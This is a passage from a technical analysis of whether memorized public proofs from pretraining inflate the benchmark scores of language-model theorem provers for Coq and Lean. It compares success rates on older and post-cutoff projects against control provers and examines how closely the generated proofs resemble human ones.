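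busycoq was already public when Thompson and colleagues collected CoqStoq. If busycoq's files compiled under Coq 8.18, Rango may have been fine-tuned on some of the proofs in Coq-BB5. Their exact-match filter wouldn't prevent this, because it compares training files only with the validation set and the benchmark, and Coq-BB5 is in neither.

The overlap may still be small or absent, since the 483 theorems that Thompson and colleagues took from Coq-BB5 may not include any from the copied folder. Searching CoqStoq's training set for busycoq, and the Coq-BB5 test for busycoq's theorems, would settle the question. Even the busycoq proofs are too recent to have been in gpt-4-0613's pretraining data.

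The coq-wigderson project is a less clear case. In an example that Kasibatla and colleagues print, the project calls its module for sets `S` and its module for maps `M`. The *Graph Coloring* chapter of Software Foundations, an older online textbook on Coq, uses the same names for the same purposes. The project's own description, *Towards the formal verification of Wigderson's algorithm* (2023), presents it as a bridge between introductory material on Coq and large developments. The project probably started from the chapter's definitions and may have taken some basic lemmas too, but the shared names don't establish that any test theorem has an older proof.

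Neither group reports checking PnVRocqLib for reused code. The project covers first-order logic, Hilbert-style logic and boolean algebra, all common subjects for Coq developments. CoqGym's goedel project, for example, proves Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Searching older repositories for PnVRocqLib's lemma names would be a reasonable first check.

### Rango against two control provers

Thompson and colleagues ran Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001 on Coq-BB5 and PnVRocqLib as well as on the CoqStoq benchmark:

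| Test theorems | Rango | Tactician | Proverbot9001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqStoq benchmark (10,396) | 3,325 (32.0%) | 2,575 (24.8%) | 2,007 (19.3%) |
| Coq-BB5 (483) | 186 (38.5%) | 163 (33.7%) | 104 (21.5%) |
| PnVRocqLib (688) | 166 (24.1%) | 168 (24.4%) | 113 (16.4%) |
| Both new projects (1,171) | 352 (30.1%) | 331 (28.3%) | 217 (18.5%) |

Rango's rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. If the theorems were independent random draws, the 95% margin of error on this change would be about 2.8 points, so the fall by itself could be due to chance.

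Tactician and Proverbot9001 have no pretrained language model, so they can serve as controls. The calculation is a difference in differences. With R for Rango's success rate and C for the control's, it is

$$D=(R_{new}-R_{old})-(C_{new}-C_{old})$$

If the new theorems are harder and this lowers both rates equally, the effect cancels out. If leakage had raised Rango's old score by five points and nothing else changed, D would be −5.

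With Tactician as the control, D is −1.9 − 3.5 = −5.4 points. With Proverbot9001, it is −1.9 − (−0.8) = −1.1 points. The margin of error is about 2.6 points for both, assuming that Rango and each control disagree on the same share of the new theorems as of the benchmark theorems. Rango therefore seems to have done worse on new projects relative to Tactician, but its change relative to Proverbot9001 is within the margin of error.

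Most of the disagreement comes from CompCert, the largest project in the benchmark. Proverbot9001 proved 21.5% of CompCert's theorems but only 16.2% of the rest, whereas Tactician did worse on CompCert than elsewhere. Leaving CompCert out of the old set brings the two results close together:

| Control | D, full benchmark | D, without CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Tactician | −5.4 | −2.9 |
| Proverbot9001 | −1.1 | −3.5 |

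Proverbot9001 may have done well on CompCert because it had trained on it. The original version trained on part of CompCert, and the version trained on CoqGym probably did too. Thompson and colleagues don't say which version they ran or whether they retrained it on CoqStoq. If it had trained on CompCert, part of its old score came from familiar proofs, and comparing Rango's fall on the new projects with Proverbot9001's small fall would hide some of Rango's. The distortion is probably modest, since an earlier Proverbot9001 proved 19.4% of the theorems in CompCert files it had not trained on.

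Tactician is also an imperfect control, because it reuses tactics from earlier proofs in the test project and so does better when a project's proofs are repetitive. Its success rate can rise because the new theorems are more alike, even if they are no easier for Rango.

Rango's lead over Tactician varies by project, from −1.4 points on zfc to 9.8 on huffman among the 12 benchmark projects. Its leads on the two new projects, 4.8 points on Coq-BB5 and −0.3 on PnVRocqLib, are within that range. Counting every project equally, the average lead is 4.6 points on the benchmark projects and 2.2 on the new ones. With only two new projects, that difference could easily come from the choice of projects. The margins of error above don't include this uncertainty, because they were calculated as if each of the 1,171 theorems in the two new projects came from a separate project.

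Kasibatla and colleagues ran the same two provers on 100 theorems from each new project and got different results. Rango proved 43 from Coq-BB5 and 30 from PnVRocqLib, while Tactician proved 22 and 23. With these samples as the new set, Rango's rate is 4.5 points higher than on the benchmark and Tactician's is 2.3 points lower, so D is +6.8. The margin of error is about 9 points, but D is positive, and leakage would be expected to make it negative.

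The two groups evidently counted different theorems. Kasibatla and colleagues found 1,446 in Coq-BB5 and 810 in PnVRocqLib, while Thompson and colleagues tested 483 and 688. The groups may have used different commits or extracted the theorems differently. Tactician proved 33.7% of the Coq-BB5 theorems in one test and 22% in the other, so the choice of theorems can affect the results more than the effect the comparison is meant to detect.

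One variant of Rango retrieves only the lines directly above the theorem. If DeepSeek-Coder had memorized whole files, those lines should be especially helpful for recalling the next proof, and the variant should do much worse on new projects. Its score fell from 31.3% to 29.9%, a slightly smaller drop than the normal version's. This evidence is indirect, but it does not support the idea that Rango often reproduces memorized proofs from the benchmark.

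The results count against a large leakage effect. If a third of Rango's benchmark proofs had depended on memory, its success rate should have fallen by about 11 points relative to a good control. None of these calculations gives a fall that large, but they can't distinguish an effect of a few points from no effect.

### Cobblestone's four samples

Cobblestone first tries CoqHammer on the whole theorem. If that fails, it prompts a language model for four complete proofs and runs them in Coq. It keeps the parts that work, then tries CoqHammer and new model-written proofs on the remaining goals. It can prompt the model for up to 20 proofs per theorem.

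Running GPT-4 on tens of thousands of theorems would have been too expensive, so Kasibatla and colleagues drew 100 at random from each of four sources: CoqGym's test set, coq-wigderson, PnVRocqLib and Coq-BB5. They compared Cobblestone with PALM, which also used gpt-4-0613. One run of PALM uses far fewer tokens than Cobblestone, so they ran PALM 15 times to make the token budgets similar. They also tested GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the proof. This baseline had the same 20 tries as Cobblestone, but no repair and no help from CoqHammer.

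| Prover | CoqGym | coq-wigderson | PnVRocqLib | Coq-BB5 | Average on new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobblestone | 48% | 38% | 44% | 43% | 41.7% |
| PALM, 15 runs | 52% | 30% | 35% | 41% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 25% | 19% | 25% | 31% | 25.0% |
| CoqHammer | 30% | 27% | 23% | 27% | 25.7% |
| Proverbot9001 | 17% | 10% | 12% | 23% | 15.0% |

CoqHammer scored 4.3 points lower on the new projects than on CoqGym, which suggests that the new theorems are somewhat harder. Relative to CoqHammer, Cobblestone fell by 2.0 points and PALM by 12.3, while GPT-4 with chain of thought gained 4.3.

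The samples are too small for precise conclusions. Cobblestone's result has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so it is consistent with either no leakage or a substantial amount. PALM's margin is between roughly 9 and 15 points, depending on how many theorems PALM and CoqHammer both prove. PALM's drop is the strongest sign of leakage in these results, but it may still be partly due to chance.

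CoqHammer is also an awkward control for Cobblestone because Cobblestone calls it repeatedly, so anything that makes a project harder for CoqHammer also makes it harder for Cobblestone, regardless of what GPT-4 has memorized. One way around this is to count only the theorems that Cobblestone proved and CoqHammer, run on its own, did not. There were 20 from CoqGym, 12 from coq-wigderson, 21 from PnVRocqLib and 16 from Coq-BB5. The average on the new projects is a little over 16, again lower than on CoqGym, but the difference is well within what chance could produce.

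Kasibatla and colleagues also ran Cobblestone without CoqHammer on two of the samples, and it proved 25 theorems from CoqGym and 16 from coq-wigderson. This 9-point drop is almost the same as the complete system's 10-point drop, even though CoqHammer alone dropped only 3 points. The drop on coq-wigderson therefore comes mainly from the part of Cobblestone that uses GPT-4. Leakage would produce this result, but so would definitions that are unusually hard for a language model to work with.

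The results of the three methods that use GPT-4 make simple recitation an unlikely explanation. If GPT-4 could write out CoqGym's proofs from memory, the chain-of-thought baseline should have benefited most directly, because Coq checks its complete scripts unchanged. But its average was exactly the same on the new projects as on CoqGym.

Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model might remember the outline of a proof but get a lemma name or a step wrong. The baseline would fail with such a script, while PALM's repair rules or Cobblestone's search could fix it. Cobblestone finished 44 of its 48 CoqGym proofs in the first round, but only 31 of its 38 proofs from coq-wigderson. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that leakage may have made more of the CoqGym attempts nearly correct from the start. The difference is consistent with that explanation, but it rests on only 4 later successes in the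 CoqGym sample and 7 in the coq-wigderson sample.

PALM could also have done worse on the newer projects for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Its developers evaluated it on CoqGym, so its repair rules may suit the errors common there. The CoqGym sample also ran on older Coq releases that Tactician and Rango don't support, so the move to newer projects changed the software as well as the theorems.

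Results with other models make Cobblestone's 10-point drop with GPT-4 weak evidence of leakage. With GPT-3.5, its success rate fell from 37% on CoqGym to 33% on coq-wigderson. With Claude 3 Opus, it fell 17 points, from 49% to 32%, even though that model's training data may include both projects. The Claude version dates from February 29, 2024, nearly two years after coq-wigderson's first commit.

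Even if Claude was trained on coq-wigderson, the exposure might have had little effect. Ecosyste.ms' *Formalization of Wigderson's graph coloring algorithm in Coq* lists only nine stars and three forks for the project, whereas CoqGym's proofs exist in many copies. A model trained on both could remember the CoqGym proofs much better.

### RAIN on a project from 2026

PnVRocqLib was no longer new when Zhou and colleagues tested their agent RAIN in 2026. They used it because it supports Coq 8.18 and because Kasibatla and colleagues had already used it. They tested RAIN on the same 100 theorems. For a newer project, they chose Parcas, a logic for proving how long parallel programs take to run.

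RAIN's main model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, released on April 24, 2026. It had 30 minutes per attempt.

| Source | First public | Sample | Success in one run | Success over ten runs per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoqStoq benchmark | By November 2023 | 100 at random | 91 of 100 | 89.8% of attempts |
| PnVRocqLib | August 2024 | Cobblestone's 100, of which 97 could run | 93 of 97 | Not reported |
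| Parcas | May 29, 2026 | 100 at random | Not reported | 93.3% of attempts |

For the first two projects, Zhou and colleagues emphasize slightly different figures, which count only theorems that the competing prover could also process. RAIN proved 84 of 93 such theorems from CoqStoq (90.3%), while PALM proved 61 after 40 tries. On PnVRocqLib, RAIN proved 68 of 71 (95.8%), while Cobblestone proved 38 with a 90-minute limit. Both older provers used the same DeepSeek model in these comparisons.

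Only the comparison between CoqStoq and Parcas tests the effect of dates. RAIN's success rate was 3.5 points higher on Parcas than on CoqStoq. The success rates of Claude Code and OpenCode, general coding agents running on the same model, were 2.7 and 3.8 points higher. If the three agents had relied heavily on remembered CoqStoq proofs, they should have done much worse on Parcas, unless its theorems are much easier.

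The Parcas theorems may be easier. Zhou and colleagues didn't run a control prover on Parcas, and they report the lengths of the human proofs only for CoqStoq. Since RAIN does worse on theorems with long human proofs, a sample with fewer of them would raise its score. The researchers also let RAIN read the source of Parcas's dependencies, which it could not do in the other tests. Even without these differences, the margin of error on the rise in RAIN's score is about 8 points, if the ten attempts on each theorem count as roughly one observation.

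The score on Parcas itself matters more than these gaps in the comparison for judging whether the agent can prove theorems that its model hasn't seen. Parcas is newer than the model, so the model couldn't have memorized its proofs unless DeepSeek updated the weights before the test. RAIN proved 98 of the 100 theorems within ten tries, which is better evidence of success on unseen proofs than a small drop between two old projects would be.

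The evidence comes from only one project by one developer, and Zhou and colleagues don't say whether its code draws on earlier public work. RAIN could read the rest of Parcas, including finished proofs. The result therefore applies to filling in a missing proof in a mostly complete project.

### How a clean test set expires

A post-cutoff project is new only in relation to a particular model. PnVRocqLib was clean for gpt-4-0613, but it had been on GitHub for 20 months when DeepSeek released the model that RAIN uses. The same project therefore has a different status in each evaluation:

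| Project | GPT-4 in Cobblestone | DeepSeek-v4-flash in RAIN |
|---|---|---|
| coq-wigderson | Newer than the stated cutoff, older than the model version | Older than the release |
| Coq-BB5 | Newer than the model version | Older than the release |
| PnVRocqLib | Newer than the model version | Older than the release |
| Parcas | Newer than the model version | Newer than the release |

If a project is older than a model's release, its dates can't rule out that it was in the training data, but they don't show that it was. This limitation applies to RAIN's 95.8% on PnVRocqLib as well as to its score on CoqStoq. A paper that cites PnVRocqLib as a post-cutoff benchmark has to check the dates again for its own model.

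Cobblestone proved 44% of the sampled PnVRocqLib theorems with GPT-4 and 53.5% of the usable ones with DeepSeek-v4-flash. The newer model is stronger, and Cobblestone had more time and a larger search budget with it. Some theorems dropped out because the project had changed or the software couldn't parse them. Exposure to PnVRocqLib's proofs may also have helped, but comparing the two percentages can't isolate its effect.

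Using a project as a benchmark can also spread its proofs. Researchers publish test data, logs and generated proofs so that others can repeat their work. A developer who excludes the original repository from a training set may still download its theorems from those files.

### Renewing the test by date

Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2025) plan to replace the test theorems in *miniCTX* regularly so that the benchmark does not expire. It has 762 Lean theorems from six sources. For each theorem, it records the project commit and when the theorem and its file were added. Software extracts this information automatically, so the developers can build a new edition from theorems added after a later cutoff.

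The benchmark uses different selection rules for old and new projects. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, is a common source of training data, so the benchmark includes only Mathlib theorems added since March 2024. The same rule applies to SciLean, a scientific computing library that had already existed for three years. For recent projects, such as a formal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture that began in November 2023, theorems are chosen at random.

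Hu and colleagues distinguish three levels of novelty: only the proof is new to the model, the surrounding code is new as well, or the whole repository is new. With a recently added Mathlib theorem, only the proof is sure to be new, because the model may know the rest of the library well. The same would be true of a recent addition to CompCert, so it couldn't show how a prover handles an unfamiliar project. Comparing results on old and new CompCert theorems could still help detect leakage, because the two groups should differ less in style and vocabulary than theorems from CompCert and PnVRocqLib do. However, the old and new theorems could differ in difficulty, because developers may prove the easier results first.

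Testing on projects newer than the model can also help separate memory from the use of material in the prompt. miniCTX includes theorems from a project about the prime number theorem that began in January 2024. GPT-4o proved 7.1% of them within eight tries when its prompt had only the theorem and a few general examples, and 31.8% when the prompt also had the preceding part of the file. On an old project, the added text might have helped the model recall a proof it had memorized. That is much less likely on theorems chosen to be newer than the model, so most of the gain probably comes from reading the file.

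Recording a date for each theorem would improve on the approach of Thompson and colleagues and Kasibatla and colleagues, who relied on the first commit of a whole Coq repository. But it wouldn't detect copied proofs. The busycoq proofs in Coq-BB5 would get the date they were added to Coq-BB5, though the originals had been public since 2023. A dated Coq benchmark would therefore also need a search for earlier copies.

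Renewing the test set makes scores from different years hard to compare, because each edition has different theorems. If a prover scores 40% on one edition and 35% on the next, the new theorems may be harder. To check, testers would have to run the same control prover on both editions, and that prover would have to support the Coq release that the newest projects need. Thompson and colleagues could not use Graph2Tac on Coq-BB5 and PnVRocqLib because it lacked this support.

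## Comparing generated proofs with public ones, and testing goals without public proofs

CompCert is older than any of the language models tested on it, so dates can't rule out leakage of its proofs. Testers can instead compare the proofs a prover finds with the public ones, since a recalled proof should resemble its source. They can also test the prover on goals that have no published proof.

### COPRA's case against leakage

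*An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2023) presents COPRA, an agent that asks GPT-4 for one tactic at a time. Each prompt contains the current proof state, the tactics that led to it, the tactics that have already failed there, and the latest error message. COPRA runs the suggested tactic, continues if it makes progress, and backtracks after several failures. It stops after 60 prompts or ten minutes.

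COPRA's main test is on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style mathematics problems in Lean. COPRA also ran on 118 of the 501 theorems in Proverbot9001's CompCert test files. Thakur and colleagues chose this smaller set to save money. They included all 98 theorems that Proverbot9001 had proved in their setup and drew the other 20 at random.

| Method | Proved, of 118 |
|---|---|
| COPRA with retrieval | 57 (48%) |
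| GPT-4, asked for a complete proof | 36 (31%) |
| GPT-3.5, asked for a complete proof | 10 (8%) |

COPRA's 48% can't be taken as its success rate on all 501 CompCert theorems, because most of the sample was theorems that an older prover, Proverbot9001, could already prove. The sample had 98 of those and 20 chosen at random from the ones Proverbot9001 couldn't prove, so each of the 20 represents about 20 theorems. If all 57 of COPRA's proofs came from the 98 easier theorems, its estimated rate on the full 501 would be about 11%. If five came from the other 20, the estimate would be about 30%.

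The test is also within-project in one respect. COPRA doesn't train on Coq proofs, but it retrieves lemmas and definitions from the CompCert files that Proverbot9001 used for training.

Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's pretraining data may have included test problems. They argue that any such overlap contributed little to COPRA's results, but their arguments concern miniF2F and are weaker for CompCert.

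They first point out that GPT-4 does poorly when asked for a complete proof, although a model that had memorized the proofs should do well. On miniF2F, it proved 13.5% of the problems this way, less than half of COPRA's best result with the same 60-prompt limit. On CompCert, it proved almost two-thirds as many theorems as COPRA, without seeing any intermediate proof states or error messages. This result is too good to support their argument, but it isn't evidence of recall either, since most of these theorems are easy.

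A low score wouldn't rule out partial recall either, since COPRA's error messages give GPT-4 a chance to repair a half-remembered proof.

The second argument is that GPT-4 is unlikely to have trained on pairs of proof states and tactics. To get these pairs for miniF2F, someone would have had to run the proofs in Lean and record the states, and only 80 of the 244 problems had public Lean proofs. But CompCert's proofs are all public, and CoqGym's 2019 data release included their proof states.

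Thakur and colleagues add that COPRA's prompts don't repeat the original theorem after the first step, which should make it hard for GPT-4 to connect a later state with a theorem it remembers. In CompCert, this can be easy. After `intros`, the main part of the proof state for `memval_inject_compose` is:

```
H  : memval_inject f v1 v2
H0 : memval_inject g v2 v3
============================
memval_inject (compose_meminj f g) v1 v3
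```

This is the whole theorem in a different layout, and its names are distinctive enough for a model to recognize.

The COPRA paper also reports that the system raised CodeLlama's score on miniF2F from 0% to 5.7%. This is good evidence that the search helps, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's suggestions came from memory.

The most direct evidence is a comparison of COPRA's 75 miniF2F proofs with those in the public repository:

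| Proof in the miniF2F repository | Proved by COPRA | Identical proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One simple tactic | 25 | 17 |
| Two tactics | 14 | 5 |
| Longer or more complex | 17 | 0 |
| None | 19 | Not applicable |

Thakur and colleagues report that about 92% of COPRA's proofs are new, setting aside simple one-tactic proofs. However, their calculation removes only the 17 one-tactic proofs that matched and keeps the eight that didn't. Removing all 25 leaves 50 proofs, of which 45 are new, but for 19 of those 45 the repository had no proof to match. COPRA's proof differed from the repository's in 26 of the 31 cases where the repository had a proof with more than a single simple tactic.

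None of the 17 longer proofs matched a public proof, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. With so few proofs, though, the true rate of exact matches could still be as high as about 16%.

Thakur and colleagues didn't make this comparison for CompCert, where every test theorem has a public proof. Retrieval would have made the result harder to interpret. For example, one of the CompCert proofs they print applies `mreg_eq`, a lemma about machine registers, and GPT-4 could have remembered that name or read it in the retrieved material.

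### How close Rango's proofs are to human ones

Thompson and colleagues compared machine-written Coq proofs with human ones for the 1,252 theorems that Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001 all proved. They measured edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. For example, it takes seven edits to turn `eapply val_inject_incr; eauto.` into `eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.`

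| Source of proof | Mean distance from human proof | Median distance | Mean number of tactics | Median number of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rango | 39.7 | 23 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Tactician | 52.8 | 37 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Proverbot9001 | 61.2 | 48 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Human | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 3 |

They used the distances to measure how human-like the generated proofs are, because a maintainer would probably find familiar-looking proofs easier to repair. The results are also relevant to leakage. Rango is the only one of the three with a pretrained language model, and its proofs are the closest to the human ones, which is what we would expect if it had memorized some of the human proofs.

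There are other good explanations. Part of Proverbot9001's distance comes from its longer proofs, since every extra tactic has to be deleted. Length can't explain the 13-character difference between Rango and Tactician, whose proofs are about equally long on average. But Rango was fine-tuned to predict the tactics that people write, and it takes finished proofs from the test project as input, often by the same author. Both should make its style more human. Tactician also reuses tactics from the project, but it takes them one at a time from the proof states that look most similar, so its complete script may prove the theorem in a different way.

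Short proofs can also coincide by chance. If two people independently choose the same tactic half of the time at each step, they will write the same three-tactic proof 12.5% of the time and the same ten-tactic proof about 0.1% of the time. COPRA's exact matches on miniF2F also became rarer as proofs got longer, falling from 17 of 25 to 5 of 14 and then 0 of 17. An identical proof is therefore weak evidence of recall at three tactics but would be very strong evidence at twenty.

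The edit-distance comparison includes only theorems that all three provers proved, so these theorems are relatively easy. They make up 38% of the theorems that Rango proved, and half of their human-written proofs have three tactics or fewer.

A large edit distance doesn't rule out recall either. A model can reproduce the one difficult step from its training data and generate the rest. Rango's proof of `memval_inject_compose`, for example, is arranged very differently from the human one but shares the line that finishes the hard case. A model could also reproduce a complete script with renamed hypotheses or a replacement for an obsolete tactic.

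A better test would compare the generated proof with everything the prover was allowed to read as well as with the hidden human proof. Let g be the generated proof, h the hidden proof, B the set of proofs in the prover's input, and d the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Then

$$E=\min_{b\in B} d(g,b)-d(g,h)$$

is large when g is much closer to the hidden proof than to anything in the input. This could still happen by chance, so testers should use only theorems with long human proofs and repeat the calculation on projects newer than the model. If E is clearly larger on the old projects, recall is a likely reason. Rango's proofs from CompCert and Coq-BB5 would be suitable material for this test.

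### Removing leaked theorems from the score

Researchers who can search the pretraining data can find the leaked theorems and recalculate the success rate without them, rather than relying on resemblance between generated and public proofs. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) did this for Lean in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*. Their 837-million-parameter model was pretrained on general web text and mathematical material, then trained on data from Lean's library. They split the theorems at random and tested the model on 3,071 of them.

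Han and colleagues searched the pretraining data for the names of the test theorems (for `nat.div_eq_sub_div`, they looked for `div_eq_sub_div`) and found 595 of them. Many of the matches were harmless, but some were in Lean files, and a few of those files contained a proof of the test theorem. Another 160 theorems had names without an underscore, which were likely to occur in ordinary text, so they counted these theorems as leaked without searching. Leaving out all 755 theorems lowered the best model's success rate from 48.4% to 47.4%.

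These two rates imply that the model proved about 51% of the omitted theorems, a rate roughly 4 percentage points higher than for the others. Theorems whose names appear on the web may be more basic, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. Even if it did, leakage would have raised the overall score by only about one percentage point.

Han and colleagues also recalculated the score by date. The model proved 45.6% of the 1,350 test theorems added to Lean's library after the general web text was collected, and 43.3% of the 544 added after the mathematical material was collected. Leakage might explain some of the decline, but the later theorems may also be harder.

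The model proved 37.1% of 2,807 theorems added after the Lean training data was extracted, a lower rate than on the original test set. The decline is more striking because the new set contains many easy theorems. A search with a fixed list of tactics proved 21.8% of the new set, compared with 9.9% of the original. Han and colleagues attribute the model's decline to definitions it had never seen. Under the original theorem split, it could train on theorems from the same files as the test theorems. The decline therefore reflects the loss of related theorems and definitions from training, as well as any loss of leaked proofs.

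The same method would be hard to use on CompCert. Some names, such as `memval_inject_compose`, are easy to search for, but COPRA's printed examples include theorems called `eq` and `gss`, which would match much unrelated text. Searching for the theorem statements instead could solve that problem.

The larger problem is that removing the leaked theorems could empty the test set. Han and colleagues' pretraining data included only Python files from GitHub, so most of Lean's library wasn't in it. But a corpus that includes Coq files probably contains much or all of CompCert.

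### Goals generated from C programs

New goals can come from programs that nobody has verified in Coq. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* took 131 small C programs, averaging 43 lines, from SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. It used Frama-C, a tool for analyzing C code, to produce proof obligations, which are theorems that together imply that a program meets its specification. This gave 641 Coq lemmas: 203 about integer overflow, 153 about functional correctness, and 285 about loop invariants, conditions that must remain true each time a loop runs.

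One of these lemmas states that an integer between −9 and 10 whose square is at least 100 must be 10, since every integer from −9 to 9 has a square of at most 81. The agent AutoRocq, running on GPT-4.1, tried 59 tactics, 48 of which failed. It then completed the proof using a lemma it had found by searching Coq's libraries for statements of the form `_ * _ <= _ * _`. GPT-4.1 may have learned that library lemma in pretraining, but it could not have memorized a published proof of this goal because there was none.

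The researchers also tested AutoRocq and earlier provers on 1,717 lemmas with public proofs, from the seven CoqGym test projects that are also in CoqStoq's benchmark. Some of the counts below follow from the relative differences that they report:

| Prover | Lemmas with public proofs (1,717) | SV-COMP lemmas (641) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | 824 (48.0%) | 198 (30.9%) |
| COPRA, with GPT-4.1 | More than 500 | 179 (27.9%) |
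| Rango | 715 (41.6%) | 139 (21.7%) |
| QEDCartographer | 302 (17.6%) | 134 (20.9%) |
| PALM, with GPT-4.1 | More than 500 | 65 (10.1%) |

AutoRocq did 17 percentage points worse on the SV-COMP lemmas, and Rango did 20 points worse. QEDCartographer, which has no pretrained language model, did 3 points better. If QEDCartographer were a good control, this contrast would suggest a large leakage effect.

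The two sets of lemmas are too different to support that conclusion. Almost half of the SV-COMP lemmas have more than 100 terms, compared with under 1% of the others. Many of the SV-COMP lemmas are also about integer arithmetic, which QEDCartographer may handle better than the subjects of the public projects.

The generated goals also lack the finished human proofs that normally surround a theorem in a project, which Rango retrieves when writing new proofs. Rango scored 21.7% on the SV-COMP lemmas, close to the 18.6% it scored without retrieval on a CoqStoq sample, so the loss of useful proofs to retrieve could explain most of its decline.

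AutoRocq gained little from reusing its own earlier proofs. On a sample of 70 SV-COMP lemmas, it proved 31 normally, 29 without the saved proofs, and 21 when it could not search Coq's libraries. The test is therefore a useful contrast to RAIN's run on Parcas, where the agent could read the rest of a human-written development.

### When a generated goal may be false

A failure on an SV-COMP lemma is hard to interpret because some of the lemmas may be unprovable. Frama-C can't find loop invariants on its own, so the researchers had a language model propose them. They tested each proposal and replaced those that failed, but testing can't show that an invariant holds in every run.

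Even a true invariant can produce a false goal. Suppose x and y both start at 0 and a loop repeats these two lines:

```
x = x + y;
y = 2 * y;
```

Both variables stay at 0, so the invariant x ≥ 0 is true in every run. Verifying it requires proving that if x ≥ 0 before a repetition, then x + y ≥ 0 afterward. The invariant doesn't restrict y, so this goal is false when, for example, x = 0 and y = −1. The invariant would also have to include y ≥ 0.

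Between them, the provers in the comparison proved 217 of the 641 lemmas, so at least that many are provable. AutoRocq's success rate on provable lemmas could be anywhere from 30.9%, if all 641 are provable, to 91%, if only those 217 are. This uncertainty doesn't affect the successes, since Coq checked all of those proofs.

### Linux kernel lemmas and ProofCoder

The researchers also tested AutoRocq on 60 lemmas about Linux kernel code, including functions that copy memory and strings. It proved 12, or 18 when it could also call CoqHammer. PALM proved 10, all with heavy use of CoqHammer, while COPRA proved seven and Rango three.

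*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* argues that the SV-COMP lemmas can be treated as free of leakage, since the researchers generated them and no reference proofs are available. It doesn't make this argument for the kernel lemmas, which come from Verker, a benchmark based on existing work to specify and verify kernel functions. People who write such specifications often publish proofs with them, either in Coq or from automatic solvers. Until somebody has searched Verker and related repositories, it is safer to assume that the kernel lemmas may have public proofs.

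Afonso and colleagues tested ProofCoder on 80 kernel lemmas and the 200 SV-COMP lemmas with the most terms (178 to 703 each). AutoRocq proved 47% of the 280 lemmas, and ProofCoder proved 60% at about half the cost.

An example from their paper suggests where the improvement comes from. The goal is to show that all array elements up to position i are valid 32-bit integers, given an invariant that covers only the positions before i. Both agents identified position i as a case to handle separately. The fact they needed for it was already among the hypotheses, but using it required expanding the definition `is_sint32`. AutoRocq looked up the definition but never expanded it in the proof, and ran out of its token budget. ProofCoder expanded it and finished the proof with `lia`.

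Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the agents. When both run on the same model, they have access to the same memorized proofs, although one may be better at repairing those the model has memorized imperfectly.

ProofCoder's 60% is about 168 lemmas. Even if all 80 kernel lemmas had public proofs and ProofCoder proved every one, it still proved about 88 of the 200 SV-COMP lemmas, or 44%. This is a cautious lower estimate of its success on goals with no human proof to recall. The estimate is plausible, since earlier provers had already solved 88 lemmas in this SV-COMP subset.

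Like a post-cutoff project, the SV-COMP lemmas will stay clean only until machine-written proofs of them reach the training data of later models.

### New proofs modeled on old ones

In all these tests, the prover receives a fixed goal. People who verify new software also have to write specifications, choose intermediate lemmas, and decide how to organize the proof. Agents began to take on some of this work in 2026, so their larger developments usefully supplement the benchmarks. How much evidence a development provides about generalization depends on what material the agent could draw on.

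An agent's proof for CertiCoq, a verified compiler for Coq's own programming language, is a clear case of adaptation. The agent wrote several thousand lines of proof for a pass that converts programs to administrative normal form (ANF), modeling them on an existing proof for a pass that converts programs to continuation-passing style (CPS). ANF gives every intermediate result a name, so `f (g x)` becomes `let y := g x in f y`. In CPS, each function receives the rest of the computation, k, as an extra argument, so the same expression becomes roughly `g x (fun y => f y k)`.

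Both conversions introduce a name for the result of `g x`, and their correctness proofs face many of the same problems. The theorem and script for the ANF pass were new, but much of the strategy was available in the CPS proof. This is good evidence that an agent can extend a mature project when somebody points it to a suitable proof to imitate. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could have found the strategy itself. Pretraining leakage is a minor concern here because the agent was openly given the most helpful proof.

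*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* starts from existing C code in a compression library. Memory safety rules out errors such as reading past the end of a buffer, but it doesn't imply that the decoder produces the right output. VST supplies the logic and tactics for reasoning about C memory, but the specifications and proofs still have to fit the particular functions. The task is closer to generalization than the CertiCoq case, provided that the agent didn't have a similar proof to follow. It also matters who wrote the specifications and loop invariants, since choosing a good invariant is often the hardest part of proving a loop correct.

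Translating theorems into another proof assistant prevents word-for-word recall of public proofs. If all the public proofs of a CompCert theorem are in Coq, a model can't recite a Lean proof of it, and a memorized Coq script won't run in Lean. Porting CompCert to Lean shows, however, that much information survives translation, so translation doesn't remove leakage altogether.

The lemma `val_inject_compose`, for example, is about two memory rearrangements in a row. The human Coq proof splits both assumptions into cases, expands the definition of the combined rearrangement, and uses the associativity of addition to combine the offsets. A Lean proof can follow the same plan with different commands and lemma names, so a model that has memorized the Coq proof has a large advantage over one that has to find the plan itself. If the agent can read CompCert's source during the port, it can get the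 plan from there without having memorized the proof.

A successful port is therefore evidence that an agent can translate proofs and work around the differences between two systems. To test whether the agent can also prove unfamiliar theorems, the testers would have to add theorems to the Lean version that have no counterpart in CompCert.
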